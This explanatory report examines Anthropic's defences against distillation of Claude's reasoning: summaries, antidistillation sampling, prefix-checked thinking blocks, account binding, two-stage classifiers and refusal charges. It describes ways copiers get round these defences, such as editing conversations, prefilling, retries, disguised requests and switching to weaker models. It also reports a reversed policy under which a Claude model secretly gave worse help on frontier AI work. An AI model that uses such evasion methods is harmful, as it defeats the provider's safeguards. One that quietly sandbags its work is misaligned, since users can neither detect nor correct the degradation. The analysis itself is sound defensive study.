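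The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's similar experiment, as O'Shei describes it, still found an advantage for exact reasoning after a light round of reinforcement learning, though a longer round might have removed it. For now, the safest reading of Anthropic's 8.6 points is that a distiller working from summaries needs more computing power and time for practice to catch up, but that summaries don't limit how good the copy can become.

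Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without specifying the copier. They describe a copier by three things: how many requests it can send, how many different problems it has to send, and what the API lets it do. Anthropic's two scores apply to a copier that trains on the text it receives. We can learn little from them about one that asks each question several times and keeps the best reply, or that rebuilds the missing steps. The companies that Anthropic has accused had thousands of accounts, so they could do both.

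### Altering the reasoning instead of hiding it

A provider could also keep showing the reasoning but make it bad training material. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and this method favours the ones that would teach a student model least.

To find them, the provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the distiller's student. It makes a slightly worse version of this stand-in by nudging its internal numbers in the direction that increases its errors. If the worse version finds a particular token more likely than the original does, then training on that token would probably push a student towards the same errors. The teacher's choice then follows a rule that, in its simplest form, is:

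weight of a token = teacher's probability × e^(λ × h)

Here h is the estimated harm to the student and λ (lambda) is the strength of defence the provider chooses. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60 percent, another 30 percent, and all others 10 percent in total. If only the second token is harmful, and λ × h is 1.1 for it, its weight roughly triples, from 30 to 90. After rescaling to a total of 100 percent, the harmful token has a probability of about 56 percent and the teacher's first choice has fallen to about 38 percent. With λ at zero, the teacher's probabilities don't change.

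Raising λ also hurts the teacher, because more of what it writes differs from what it would otherwise have written. Libon and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 40 percent for the student and 20 percent for the teacher. Few customers would accept a 20 percent loss in a model they pay for. Summarising avoids this loss because it leaves Claude's answers unchanged.

Even that protection was fragile. Libon and colleagues repeated the original test with 5,231 arithmetic problems and a copier who made a little more effort. The altered reasoning often contained repeated passages, and deleting them recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Asking the teacher again whenever it got a problem wrong recovered more. With twice as many requests as problems, the student regained almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings tested.

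A provider can't easily forbid these extra requests, because honest customers also ask again when they get a wrong answer, and the stronger the defence, the more often they will need to. A limit strict enough to stop the copier would therefore stop honest customers too.

Libon and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the customer writes the opening of the model's reply. Starting every reply with the word "First" added about 5 more points to the student's accuracy. Some providers still allow prefilling, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

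*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling also makes the model more expensive to run and can cause its reasoning to switch languages partway through answering an English question. Customers who want to follow the reasoning have to read through these switches, which a distiller can filter out. For this reason, *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that developers should judge a defence by its cost and the readability of its output, as well as by how much it weakens the student.

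Anthropic seems to have experimented with another kind of deception. Libon and colleagues cite leaked Claude Code source code indicating that the API added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the system prompt. Anyone who recorded these sessions for training would have collected the fake tools along with the real ones. The leak also showed that Anthropic was summarising the reasoning Claude wrote between tool uses.

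### What honest customers lose

Hiding the reasoning also hides it from people who have no interest in copying Claude. O'Shei, writing about OpenAI's similar restrictions, objects that users pay for this text and need it to see what their AI agents are doing. He argues that the reasoning, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If people cannot see it, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices.

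The complaint about payment is that customers are billed for reasoning they can't read. If Claude writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, Anthropic charges for all 6,000, whether it shows the customer a 300-token summary or nothing. Some charge is reasonable because the reasoning costs money to compute, but the customer has no text to check the bill against.

The loss of oversight is more troubling. Suppose a company has an agent delete old files from its server. The agent's reasoning might show that it knew the backup hadn't finished but decided to go ahead because the user wants the job done today. Anyone who read that would stop it. A summary might include only that the agent checked the backup and is now deleting the files. That would be true, but the company wouldn't learn that the backup was unfinished until someone needed one of the deleted files.

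Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas and that customers keep the full benefit of Claude's reasoning while the company prevents misuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* defends protecting exact reasoning on grounds of cyber safety. These are good reasons to keep the text from distillers, but the owner of the server, who benefits from better answers, still loses a means of checking them. The provider can still examine the original reasoning, but it doesn't know the owner's files or which of them matter.

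Customers can still see which tools an agent wants to use, and their software can require approval before the agent deletes anything. Anthropic has also begun to offer short progress updates that some Claude models write between tool uses, which developers can read even when they leave the summaries off. In an update, Claude might explain which fault it has found and which file it will edit next. These updates help developers follow the work, but they are less likely than the original reasoning to reveal a doubt that Claude considered and dismissed.

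## How preserved thinking limits the reuse of Claude's reasoning

Summaries hide Claude's full reasoning, but the full text still leaves Anthropic's servers, encrypted in thinking blocks. Anthropic's preserved thinking rules require an unchanged conversation and limit which Claude models can read these blocks. For several of the newest models, the rules also limit which accounts can use them.

### Why the blocks travel back and forth

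Developers' software has to send the whole conversation with every request because Claude retains nothing from earlier ones. Anthropic says that Claude Code does this each time the user sends a message, so most of each request repeats the previous one.

The thinking blocks matter most when Claude is using tools. For example, the owner of an online shop might ask a coding assistant built on Claude why the site charges some customers postage twice. Claude considers several explanations, rules out two and asks for the file that calculates postage. The assistant sends the file in a new request. If that request left out the earlier reasoning, Claude would have the file but no record of what it had ruled out or what it was looking for. Anthropic therefore requires developers to return thinking blocks while Claude is using tools, and recommends returning them for the rest of the conversation too.

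The encrypted copy is in a part of the block called the signature. When a block comes back, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and restores the original reasoning to the text that Claude reads. The signature also lets the API check that Claude wrote the reasoning, so a developer can't pass off invented reasoning as Claude's. Claude never receives the summary that the developer may see.

Anthropic could avoid this traffic by storing every conversation itself. Since November 2, developers have been able to test a similar feature called "message threads", according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The API keeps a thread on the server, so the developer's software sends only the new messages. But a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a shop owner who comes back after lunch still depends on the developer's copy of the conversation.

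That copy is vulnerable because altering the earlier conversation could make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic says that distillers commonly do this and that descriptions of the technique are public.

### Checking the earlier conversation

Anthropic calls its test for such alterations the prefix check. The API compares the prefix (everything before a returned thinking block, including Claude's own replies) with what was there when Claude wrote the block.

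If anything has changed, the API normally rejects the whole request with a 400 error, the standard web code for a faulty request. Sending the same request again produces the same error. Developers can instead choose a setting that drops the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without the reasoning in them. Neither outcome helps a distiller, because Claude doesn't read that reasoning in either case.

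Such a check commonly uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text that changes if even one letter of the text does. The API could seal a fingerprint of the earlier conversation inside each block and recalculate it when the block comes back. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error message usually identifies what changed, such as the tools or the first message that differs, so Anthropic's version probably uses more than one fingerprint per block.

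In a simpler version of the shop's conversation, Claude uses no tools, and there are three messages from the owner and two thinking blocks:

1. The owner asks why some customers pay postage twice.
2. Claude writes thinking block A and answers that the site charges postage for every parcel in an order.
3. The owner asks for a repair that covers orders within Britain.
4. Claude writes thinking block B and supplies the repaired code.
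5. The owner asks for a test of the repair.

The last message is new, but it comes after both blocks. Nothing before them has changed, so both are valid, and Claude can use all its earlier reasoning when it writes the test.

Now suppose the software changes the owner's second message to mention Europe instead of Britain before sending the conversation back. Block A stays valid because it comes before that message, but Block B comes after it and fails the check. Changing the owner's first message invalidates both blocks, because both come after it. Changing the system prompt or the tools also invalidates both, since these precede the whole conversation.

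The API rejects the request if even one block fails. If the developer has chosen to drop failed blocks instead, Claude loses only block B after the edit to the second message, but loses both A and B after the edit to the first.

The check stops distillers from putting captured reasoning into conversations they design. Claude will read block B only after the messages that originally led to it. Classifiers still handle new messages that ask for the reasoning.

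Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* describes which smaller changes count. If a message links to an image, the API compares the image itself, so changing the link passes, but replacing the file fails even if the link stays the same. Developers can change how much effort Claude puts into its next answer. They can also delete old thinking blocks to save space, but only starting with the oldest. For example, the shop's software could delete block A and keep block B. If the conversation had a third block, deleting only B would invalidate it.

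### Limiting which models can read a block

Anthropic also limits which models can read each other's reasoning. The table shows the combinations allowed on the Claude API. Some cloud platforms allow fewer. Mythos has the same capabilities as Fable but is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2, and Sonnet and Haiku rank below Opus.

| Model that wrote the block | Other models that can read it |
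|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines | every Claude model |

Among the newer models, reasoning can generally pass from a weaker model to a stronger one but not back. The main exception is Fable 5.1, which can't read reasoning blocks from the later Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Anthropic says the restriction prevents less capable models with weaker safeguards from receiving its advanced models' reasoning. Without it, a distiller could have Fable do the reasoning and then try to extract it through whichever Claude model was most likely to reveal it. Distillers do look for the model that is easiest to exploit. Zhipu,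 for example, gave up on Fable and moved to Opus 4.6.

When a model can't read a block, the API drops the block for that request without charging for it or returning an error. This is sensible because honest developers often switch models mid-conversation, for instance to save money on routine work.

The shop's software might have used Fable 5.1 for the first two answers and then switched to Opus 5.5 for the test. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the API drops blocks A and B. Opus 5.5 still sees the owner's messages and the repaired code, but it has to work out anything else it needs, and it writes its own thinking block, block C, as it does so.

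The owner then asks a harder question, and the software switches back to Fable 5.1, which can read A and B again because the API left the developer's copy of the conversation unchanged. On the Claude API it can also read C. Anthropic doesn't treat a dropped block as a change to the conversation, so all three pass the prefix check. The reasoning is permanently lost only if the software deletes A and B when it switches models.

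The API can also switch models automatically. If the developer has allowed it, certain requests that Anthropic's classifiers refuse on Fable 5.2 can go to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead. Neither model can read Fable 5.2's reasoning, so a customer whose harmless question is mistakenly flagged gets an answer from a weaker model without the earlier reasoning. When the conversation returns to Fable 5.2, it can read both its own reasoning and the substitute model's.

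### Tying blocks to an account

Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If any other account sends one, the API drops it without returning an error, and Claude answers without that reasoning.

An account here usually means a whole organisation, however many people or API keys it has. On Amazon's Bedrock platform it means the customer's Amazon Web Services account, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, it means a Google Cloud project. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so a retailer's website and customer service teams can move a conversation between their separate accounts if both have the same parent.

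One of Anthropic's two reasons for account binding is to stop distillers from moving harvested transcripts to new accounts after it bans the old ones. A distiller that switched to a second pool of accounts after a ban, as Alibaba's operators did, would be unable to use any thinking blocks from the first pool. It could still use the answers and any summaries it had saved, because it can read those without Claude. The same applies to a company that buys transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

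The second reason for account binding is privacy. A thinking block may repeat personal information from the conversation, such as a customer's address, where someone reading the transcript can't see it. A developer might remove the address from every visible message and then share the transcript with a contractor. Account binding prevents the contractor from using the block in an unrelated account, so the reasoning inside stays private.

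Account binding mainly matters after a ban and does little against a distiller whose accounts are still open. With a little record-keeping, a proxy network can return each block to the account that produced it. If a reseller serves a thousand customers from one organisation, they all count as one account, so one customer's blocks would work for another.

The API can also leave out a block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. This applies to requests to Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models. A ban can therefore make an account's stored reasoning useless to other accounts, even when the model that wrote it has no account binding.

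### Introducing the rules with new models

Anthropic introduced these rules as it released new models, so developers who stayed on older models were not affected. The table shows how the default rules grew stricter in 2026.

| Date | Model | Accounts subject to the prefix check by default | Account binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | created on or after August 31, 2026 | no |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | created on or after August 31, 2026 | no |
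| September 28 | Sonnet 5.5 | created on or after August 31, 2026 | yes |
| October 7 | Haiku 5.5 | created on or after August 31, 2026 | yes |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | all | yes |

Mythos 5.1 came out on the same day as Fable 5.1 but did not run the prefix check at first. Anthropic now includes it among the models with preserved thinking.

On the models released in September and October, when an older account sends a thinking block, the API still checks whether the earlier conversation has changed. It records any mismatch but lets Claude read the block, unless the developer has asked for enforcement. Since September 14, the API's replies have included these records for developers to see. Before moving to a model that rejects edited conversations, an established company can use the records to find which of its programs make edits. The records could also help Anthropic notice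 exempt accounts that edit conversations unusually often.

The exemption for older accounts ended only on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Those models were released four weeks after the October announcement, so their stricter rules can't have contributed to the reduction Anthropic reported in it.

### What honest developers have to change

People who use Claude Code or the Claude.ai chat service don't have to do anything, because Anthropic's software manages their conversations. Developers whose own programs assemble each request have to manage the conversations themselves. Many of those programs edit earlier messages for reasons unrelated to distillation.

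Anthropic expects the most common problem to be context compaction, in which a program replaces older messages with a summary. Long conversations need this because a model can read only a limited amount at once and tends to answer less well as a conversation grows. Suppose the shop's assistant summarises the first 50 messages of a 60-message conversation and keeps the last ten word for word. Claude wrote the thinking blocks in those ten after reading the original 50 messages, but the blocks now follow a summary. They therefore fail the prefix check, even though the summary was only meant to save space.

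Anthropic instead has the API write the summary. The program requests a summary, receives it in a signed block, and replaces the 50 messages with that block. Because Anthropic signed the block, the API can recognise it as a legitimate substitute, and the last ten messages can keep their thinking under certain conditions. This option became available for testing on September 14, two weeks after the prefix check took effect for new accounts.

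Anthropic's *Compaction overview* compares it with two other methods. A developer's own summariser can keep the recent messages but not their thinking. The same is true when the API automatically compacts a conversation at a set length and the developer then puts recent messages back. A program that replaces the entire conversation with a summary avoids this problem because no old thinking blocks remain. The model aggregator OpenRouter also tells its customers that this kind of compaction never fails the check.

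Developers who only want to clear out old material can also have the API do it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the API can remove old tool results or reasoning after it receives a request but before Claude reads it. The developer's copy stays complete, so the thinking blocks stay valid.

Temporary reminders cause a similar problem. A program might tell Claude that the user can't see a tool's output, then delete the reminder before the next request. The deletion changes the text that precedes any thinking block Claude wrote after reading the reminder. Since September 1, developers have been able to test system messages that expire. Claude reads such a message until the user's next message arrives, then the API hides it from Claude at no charge. The expired message stays in the stored conversation, so the text before later thinking blocks doesn't change.

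Programs also change Claude's tools as a job develops. The shop's assistant might start with a tool that only reads files and, once the owner approves the repair, receive one that edits them. Rewriting the list of tools would invalidate every earlier thinking block, so Anthropic now lets developers add the change as a new message at the point where it takes effect. Anthropic began testing this on July 24, before the prefix check existed, because rewriting the list was already making requests more expensive.

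On Fable 5.2, if an outside server that Claude connects to changes its list of tools between requests, the API treats the change as an edit, even though the developer has changed nothing. Developers can avoid this by keeping the list the same throughout a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says such changes don't count as edits with blocks from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

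Removing sensitive information has no comparable solution. If a customer pastes a card number into the first message and the developer later deletes it from the stored conversation, the deletion invalidates every thinking block after that message. Those blocks may also repeat the number in encrypted form, where the developer can't find it. Anthropic therefore tells developers to delete every thinking block after the first place where the information appears, so the reasoning in those blocks can't be reused.

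A developer who can't fix a program immediately can let the API drop the blocks that fail. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may have to redo the lost reasoning and write much more as a result. On Fable 5.2, writing 6,000 tokens costs 24 cents, while reading them from the prompt cache, which stores the recently processed opening of a conversation, costs about a tenth of a cent.

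A dropped block also makes the rest of the conversation more expensive, because the API can reuse the cache only up to the first change. If 100,000 tokens follow the dropped block, reading them from the cache on Fable 5.2 costs 2 cents, while processing them again costs at least 80 cents.

This price difference also gave many developers a reason to leave earlier messages alone before the prefix check existed, because any edit near the start of a long conversation lost them most of the cache's benefit. The new rule adds the most work for developers who accepted the higher price to shorten conversations or gain more control over what Claude reads. Some of them also have fewer replacements available, because several are still in testing and don't work on every cloud platform.

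### Older accounts and older models

The clearest gap is the exemption for accounts created before August 31. Unless the owners of these accounts choose otherwise, users can still edit the conversation before a thinking block on Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models. A distiller who steals an API key from one of these accounts also gets the exemption, which probably makes old accounts more valuable to resellers too.

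The gap is widest on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which also lack account binding. On those models, only Anthropic's classifiers and the limits on which models can read a block restrict an older account in good standing.

Intermediaries make the cutoff less certain. OpenRouter tells customers that enforcement of the prefix check on Fable 5.1 varies by provider. Some providers already return the error, and OpenRouter warns that others could start. Until they do, a distiller who opens a new account with an aggregator might avoid the check they would face with a new Anthropic account.

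Another gap is that Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which are older models that developers can still use, don't run the prefix check for any account. Every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8, so the limits on sharing reasoning between models don't protect those blocks. Account binding doesn't cover them either.

Distillers who turn to Opus 4.8 because the newer models are better protected still get a very good teacher model. Anthropic's student model scored well after training on Opus 4.8's reasoning, and Zhipu used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect that reasoning.

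Anthropic presumably accepts this gap because closing it would disrupt honest customers. If newer models stopped reading older blocks, every conversation that moved from Opus 4.8 to a newer model would lose its earlier reasoning. Applying the prefix check to the older models would break programs that developers wrote before the rule existed.

The gap should shrink as Anthropic retires old models. It retired Opus 4.1 in August and is scheduled to retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A retired model can't produce new thinking blocks, but newer models can still read the blocks distillers have already stored.

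## Screening requests that try to extract reasoning

Anthropic uses classifiers to catch new messages that ask Claude to repeat its earlier reasoning. Preserved thinking does not block these messages. Radar Digital reports that the classifier system has two stages and that, at the time of the October announcement, it protected models such as Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's developer help page *Refusals and fallback* lists the same five models, plus Haiku 5.5, as having classifiers that can decline a request. Opus 4.8 is on neither list and also lacks the prefix check, so distillers who turn to it probably face less resistance.

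### A quick check, then a closer one

A two-stage classifier checks every request using little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic published such a design in January 2026, but it was meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Two-stage screening saves compute because few requests need the closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version in which the quick classifier used about a third as much compute as the closer one and sent it about 10 percent of traffic. If the quick check uses 1 unit of compute per request and the closer one uses 3, checking 1,000 requests closely would take 3,000 units. With two stages, the quick check takes 1,000 units and the closer check of 100 requests takes 300, for a total of 1,300.

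The quick check accounts for more than three-quarters of that total, so Anthropic looked for one that needed less computation. It chose a linear probe, which uses the internal numbers that Claude calculates anyway as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how suspicious the exchange looks. It also averages its scores over a run of tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

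Anthropic tested this version for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which read each request together with Claude's reply. The system then used a weighted mix of the two scores to decide whether to flag the query for refusal. It flagged 0.05 percent of all queries, clearing more than 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe had passed on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 percent more computation, compared with nearly 24 percent for the first generation.

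The quick check needs to catch nearly all attacks, because the closer classifier examines only the requests that the quick check flags. Wrongly flagging harmless requests matters less, because the closer classifier will usually clear them. If the quick check flags 98 percent of attacks and the closer classifier confirms 97 percent of those, the system catches about 95 percent, and improving the closer classifier alone could raise that to at most 98 percent.

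### What may carry over from the weapons classifiers

Radar Digital confirms that the classifiers for reasoning extraction also have two stages, but does not say whether the quick check is a probe, how much traffic goes on to the closer check or what the screening costs. The figures for the weapons classifiers therefore show only what a two-stage system can achieve, and this one may perform differently.

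A distiller can ask Claude to disguise the reasoning it repeats, so that the reply looks harmless by itself. A classifier that checks the request as well as the reply is more likely to recognise the disguised reasoning.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the weapons classifiers over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues define this as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The testers found no technique that worked on all eight. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find such techniques for the earlier two-stage version, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

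Someone who wants a weapon may need only a few answers, so a single request that gets past the classifier could be disastrous. A distiller needs many thousands of pieces of reasoning, so a classifier that blocks 95 percent of requests would withhold most of what the distiller needs, provided each request has the same chance of getting through. But a technique that gets past the classifier once may work every time until Anthropic notices. The laboratory that sent 12,000 test requests was looking for such techniques.

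Disguising a request may also do less damage to the output distillers want. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while using techniques that hide the subject of an exchange. Its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one technique and 32 percent with another. Claude had to solve those problems under the disguise, but a distiller who wants the reasoning in an existing thinking block only needs Claude to repeat something it wrote under normal conditions. Claude might make mistakes in repeating it, but the disguise wouldn't affect the quality of the original reasoning.

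According to Radar Digital, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all of the new defences.

### What a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent means

Radar Digital gives the classifiers' false-positive rate as below 0.1 percent. That would normally mean they wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, but Radar Digital doesn't specify the denominator. Anthropic's developer documentation mentions only "low volumes of false positives".

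Even under the usual definition, we can't tell from the rate alone how many refusals are mistakes, because that also depends on how common attacks are. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers: 10 million requests, a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1 percent, and a classifier that catches 95 percent of attacks.

| | If 0.5% of requests are attacks | If 0.01% of requests are attacks |
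|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks refused | 47,500 | 950 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,950,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 9,950 | 9,999 |
| Share of refusals that are right | about 83% | about 9% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns and makes nearly the same number of mistakes. There are simply far fewer attacks to catch in the second. In general:

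share of refusals that are right = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. With the table's values for d and f, most refusals are wrong when fewer than about one request in 950 is an attack. If the false-positive rate were 0.01 percent, which would also count as "below 0.1 percent", the share of refusals that are right would rise to about 98 percent in the first case and 49 percent in the second.

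It also matters whether a refusal rate is measured over all requests or only harmless ones. In the first column, the classifier refuses 0.57 percent of all requests, nearly six times its false-positive rate. In the second, it refuses 0.11 percent, almost the same as its false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define the weapons classifiers' 0.05 percent refusal rate as the share of all queries refused, rightly or wrongly, while Anthropic's post for general readers describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference is small if weapons requests are very rare, but it could be larger for distillation because distillers send millions of requests.

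The mistakes are also spread unevenly across customers, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a property company uses Claude to sort tenants' repair requests. For each one, Claude fills in an urgency field and a "reasoning" field that staff read when they disagree with the urgency rating. Anthropic lists a reasoning field in structured output among the common causes of these refusals. Because the company's program sends the same instructions every time, it could have hundreds of requests refused in a day while thousands of other customers have none.

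Anthropic might not count those refusals as false positives. On its help page, Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger each of the other four named categories of refusal, but it gives no such warning for reasoning extraction. If Anthropic counts any request for Claude's reasoning as a correct match, whatever the customer's purpose, the published rate leaves out some of the honest customers whom the classifier inconveniences most.

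### What a refused developer sees

When a classifier refuses a request, the API sends back a successful response with no answer in it, instead of an error code. One field gives "refusal" as the reason Claude stopped, and another usually gives one of five categories.

| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | malware or ways to exploit software flaws | no |
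| bio | dangerous laboratory methods | yes |
| frontier_llm | developing AI models that compete with Anthropic's | yes |
| reasoning_extraction | having Claude reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | yes |
| general_harms | other subjects that Anthropic's usage policy restricts | no |

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these responses. The property company might first learn of the problem when staff notice that repair requests have stopped receiving ratings. A classifier can also stop Claude partway through an answer, and the developer should then discard the partial answer.

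Retrying a refused request on the same model usually produces another refusal. For most categories of refusal, a different Claude model can often answer instead, and the API can switch models automatically. This applied to distillation too when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. The launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that Opus 4.8 would automatically handle flagged distillation requests and that users would be told.

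Anthropic now recommends no fallback model for reasoning extraction and tells developers to change the prompt instead. This makes sense because a fallback model that agreed to the request could reveal its own reasoning, and Opus 4.8's reasoning is also worth copying. Developers can still name up to three fallback models, but naming Opus 4.8 would do little to recover Fable's earlier reasoning, because Opus 4.8 can't read Fable's thinking blocks.

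Anthropic still allows developers to ask for a short explanation of an answer, the evidence behind it or a summary of what Claude did. Developers can also switch on summaries of Claude's thinking. The property company could instead ask for one sentence justifying each urgency rating, which its staff would probably find just as useful.

The wording a developer needs to change to satisfy the classifier may be in the system prompt or a tool description, so it can take some work to find. On models that enforce the prefix check, changing either one mid-conversation also invalidates the earlier thinking blocks, so the developer may have to start a new conversation.

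### Charging for refusals

Developers also pay for some of these refusals. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, from when Fable 5 was new, says that a refusal before any output was free and did not count against the customer's rate limits, which cap how much an account can send in a given time. On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals before any output in three categories, including reasoning extraction, at the usual price of the model that ran the request. All refusals now count against the rate limits, even free ones. If a classifier stops Claude partway through an answer, the customer pays for the request and the text already sent.

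Customers may object to paying for requests that Anthropic wrongly refuses. On Fable 5.1, which costs $10 per million input tokens, a 400-token request costs less than half a cent. But a request containing a 100,000-token conversation costs $1 if none of it is cached, and automatic retries might repeat that charge several times before anyone notices.

Anthropic says it charges for some refusals "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". This is reasonable, because distillers could otherwise test one wording after another for free. Anthropic charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives, and says the list may change as it keeps measuring.

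The charge deters careless mass collection much more than careful testing. If a laboratory sent 12,000 test requests of 1,000 tokens each to Fable 5.1 and the classifiers refused them all, it would pay $120, which is trivial for an AI company. If it sent a million requests of 20,000 tokens each, the refusals would cost $200,000 before any discount for cached text. Rate limits may do more to deter testing, since each failed attempt now uses up some of the account's capacity.

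Resellers who use stolen cards or API keys won't pay in any case, because the charge falls on someone else.

Wrong refusals probably cost honest customers little as a group. In the hypothetical example, the 9,950 wrong refusals would cost about $2,000 in total if each involved 20,000 tokens on Fable 5.1, spread over nearly 10 million legitimate requests. But a few customers whose prompts are often wrongly refused could pay most of that. Anthropic could refund mistakes that it confirms on review without making testing free for distillers again. Its help page tells developers to contact support if a reworded request still fails, but doesn't mention refunds.

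The policy also relies on the false-positive rate staying low as Anthropic changes its models and classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, in June, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. By September, Anthropic considered false positives in biology, among other categories, rare enough to charge for refusals. The protein question triggered a different classifier from the one for reasoning extraction, but it shows how badly a new filter can misjudge ordinary requests at first.

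### The hidden interventions of June 2026

Developers can see when a request is refused for reasoning extraction. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic also announced an intervention that users would not see. According to the model's system card, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, this intervention applied to people who used Claude to help develop leading AI models, for instance by building the software that trains a model across many computers or by designing the chips.

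Anthropic would make Claude less effective on these requests, rather than have it refuse or switch to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, using steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adjusting a small part of the model through extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The system card contrasted these hidden measures with Anthropic's visible interventions against distillation.

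Hidden interventions make mistakes much harder to correct. Suppose a university researcher asks for help with a training program and a classifier wrongly flags it as work on a competing model. The researcher receives poor code, has no reason to suspect a safeguard, and may conclude that the idea doesn't work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the boundary between developing leading models and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's classifiers have tended to flag too much. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" on subjects where the work might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

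Anthropic soon reversed the policy, announcing on June 11 that flagged requests about developing leading models would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It apologized, saying "We made the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026). WinBuzzer describes the affected requests as suspected distillation, but the announcement it quotes refers to "frontier LLM development". Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5 listed only the cyber, biology and reasoning extraction categories, but the June help page added "frontier_llm".

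The restriction therefore remains, but developers can now see when it applies. Since September they have also paid for these refusals. The restriction may also hinder distillers at a later stage of their work. SenseTime used Claude to write distillation software, and a request for such software could fall under "frontier_llm" even if the user never asked for Claude's reasoning.

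## Banning accounts and blocking proxy networks

Refusing a request leaves the account open for another attempt, so Anthropic also tries to find and close the accounts behind a campaign. It has to compare accounts to find them, because each account in a well-run campaign can look like an ordinary customer's.

### Recognising a campaign

In February, Anthropic gave an example of the kind of prompt that distillers had sent repeatedly, in which Claude is asked to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Distillers want that reasoning as training material, but a legitimate customer such as a pension fund would also have good reasons to ask for it.

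Suppose 400 accounts each send 30 requests of this kind a day. Each account on its own would look like a busy analyst, but together they send 12,000 requests built on one template, with only the data changed. Four hundred real analysts would also want help with emails and presentations, but these accounts ask only for analysis with the reasoning written out. They share 25 payment cards and start and stop at the same moments. When one account reaches its usage limit, another takes the next item on the list within seconds.

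DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which Anthropic took as a sign of load balancing, or spreading work across accounts to collect more, survive the loss of some accounts and avoid notice. The requests were also suspicious because they had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, which few customers need in bulk.

Each clue is weak by itself. Everyone who uses a popular coding tool sends Claude the same system prompt, and office workers in one city tend to start at the same hour. The clues are much stronger together. If one honest account in 100 shares a card with others, one in 50 sends mostly near-identical requests, and one in 100 is active at the same times as a group of other accounts, only two honest accounts in a million would show all three clues by coincidence. But that figure holds only if the clues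 are unrelated, and a small company that opens ten accounts, pays for them with one card and runs the same program on each would show all three for an innocent reason.

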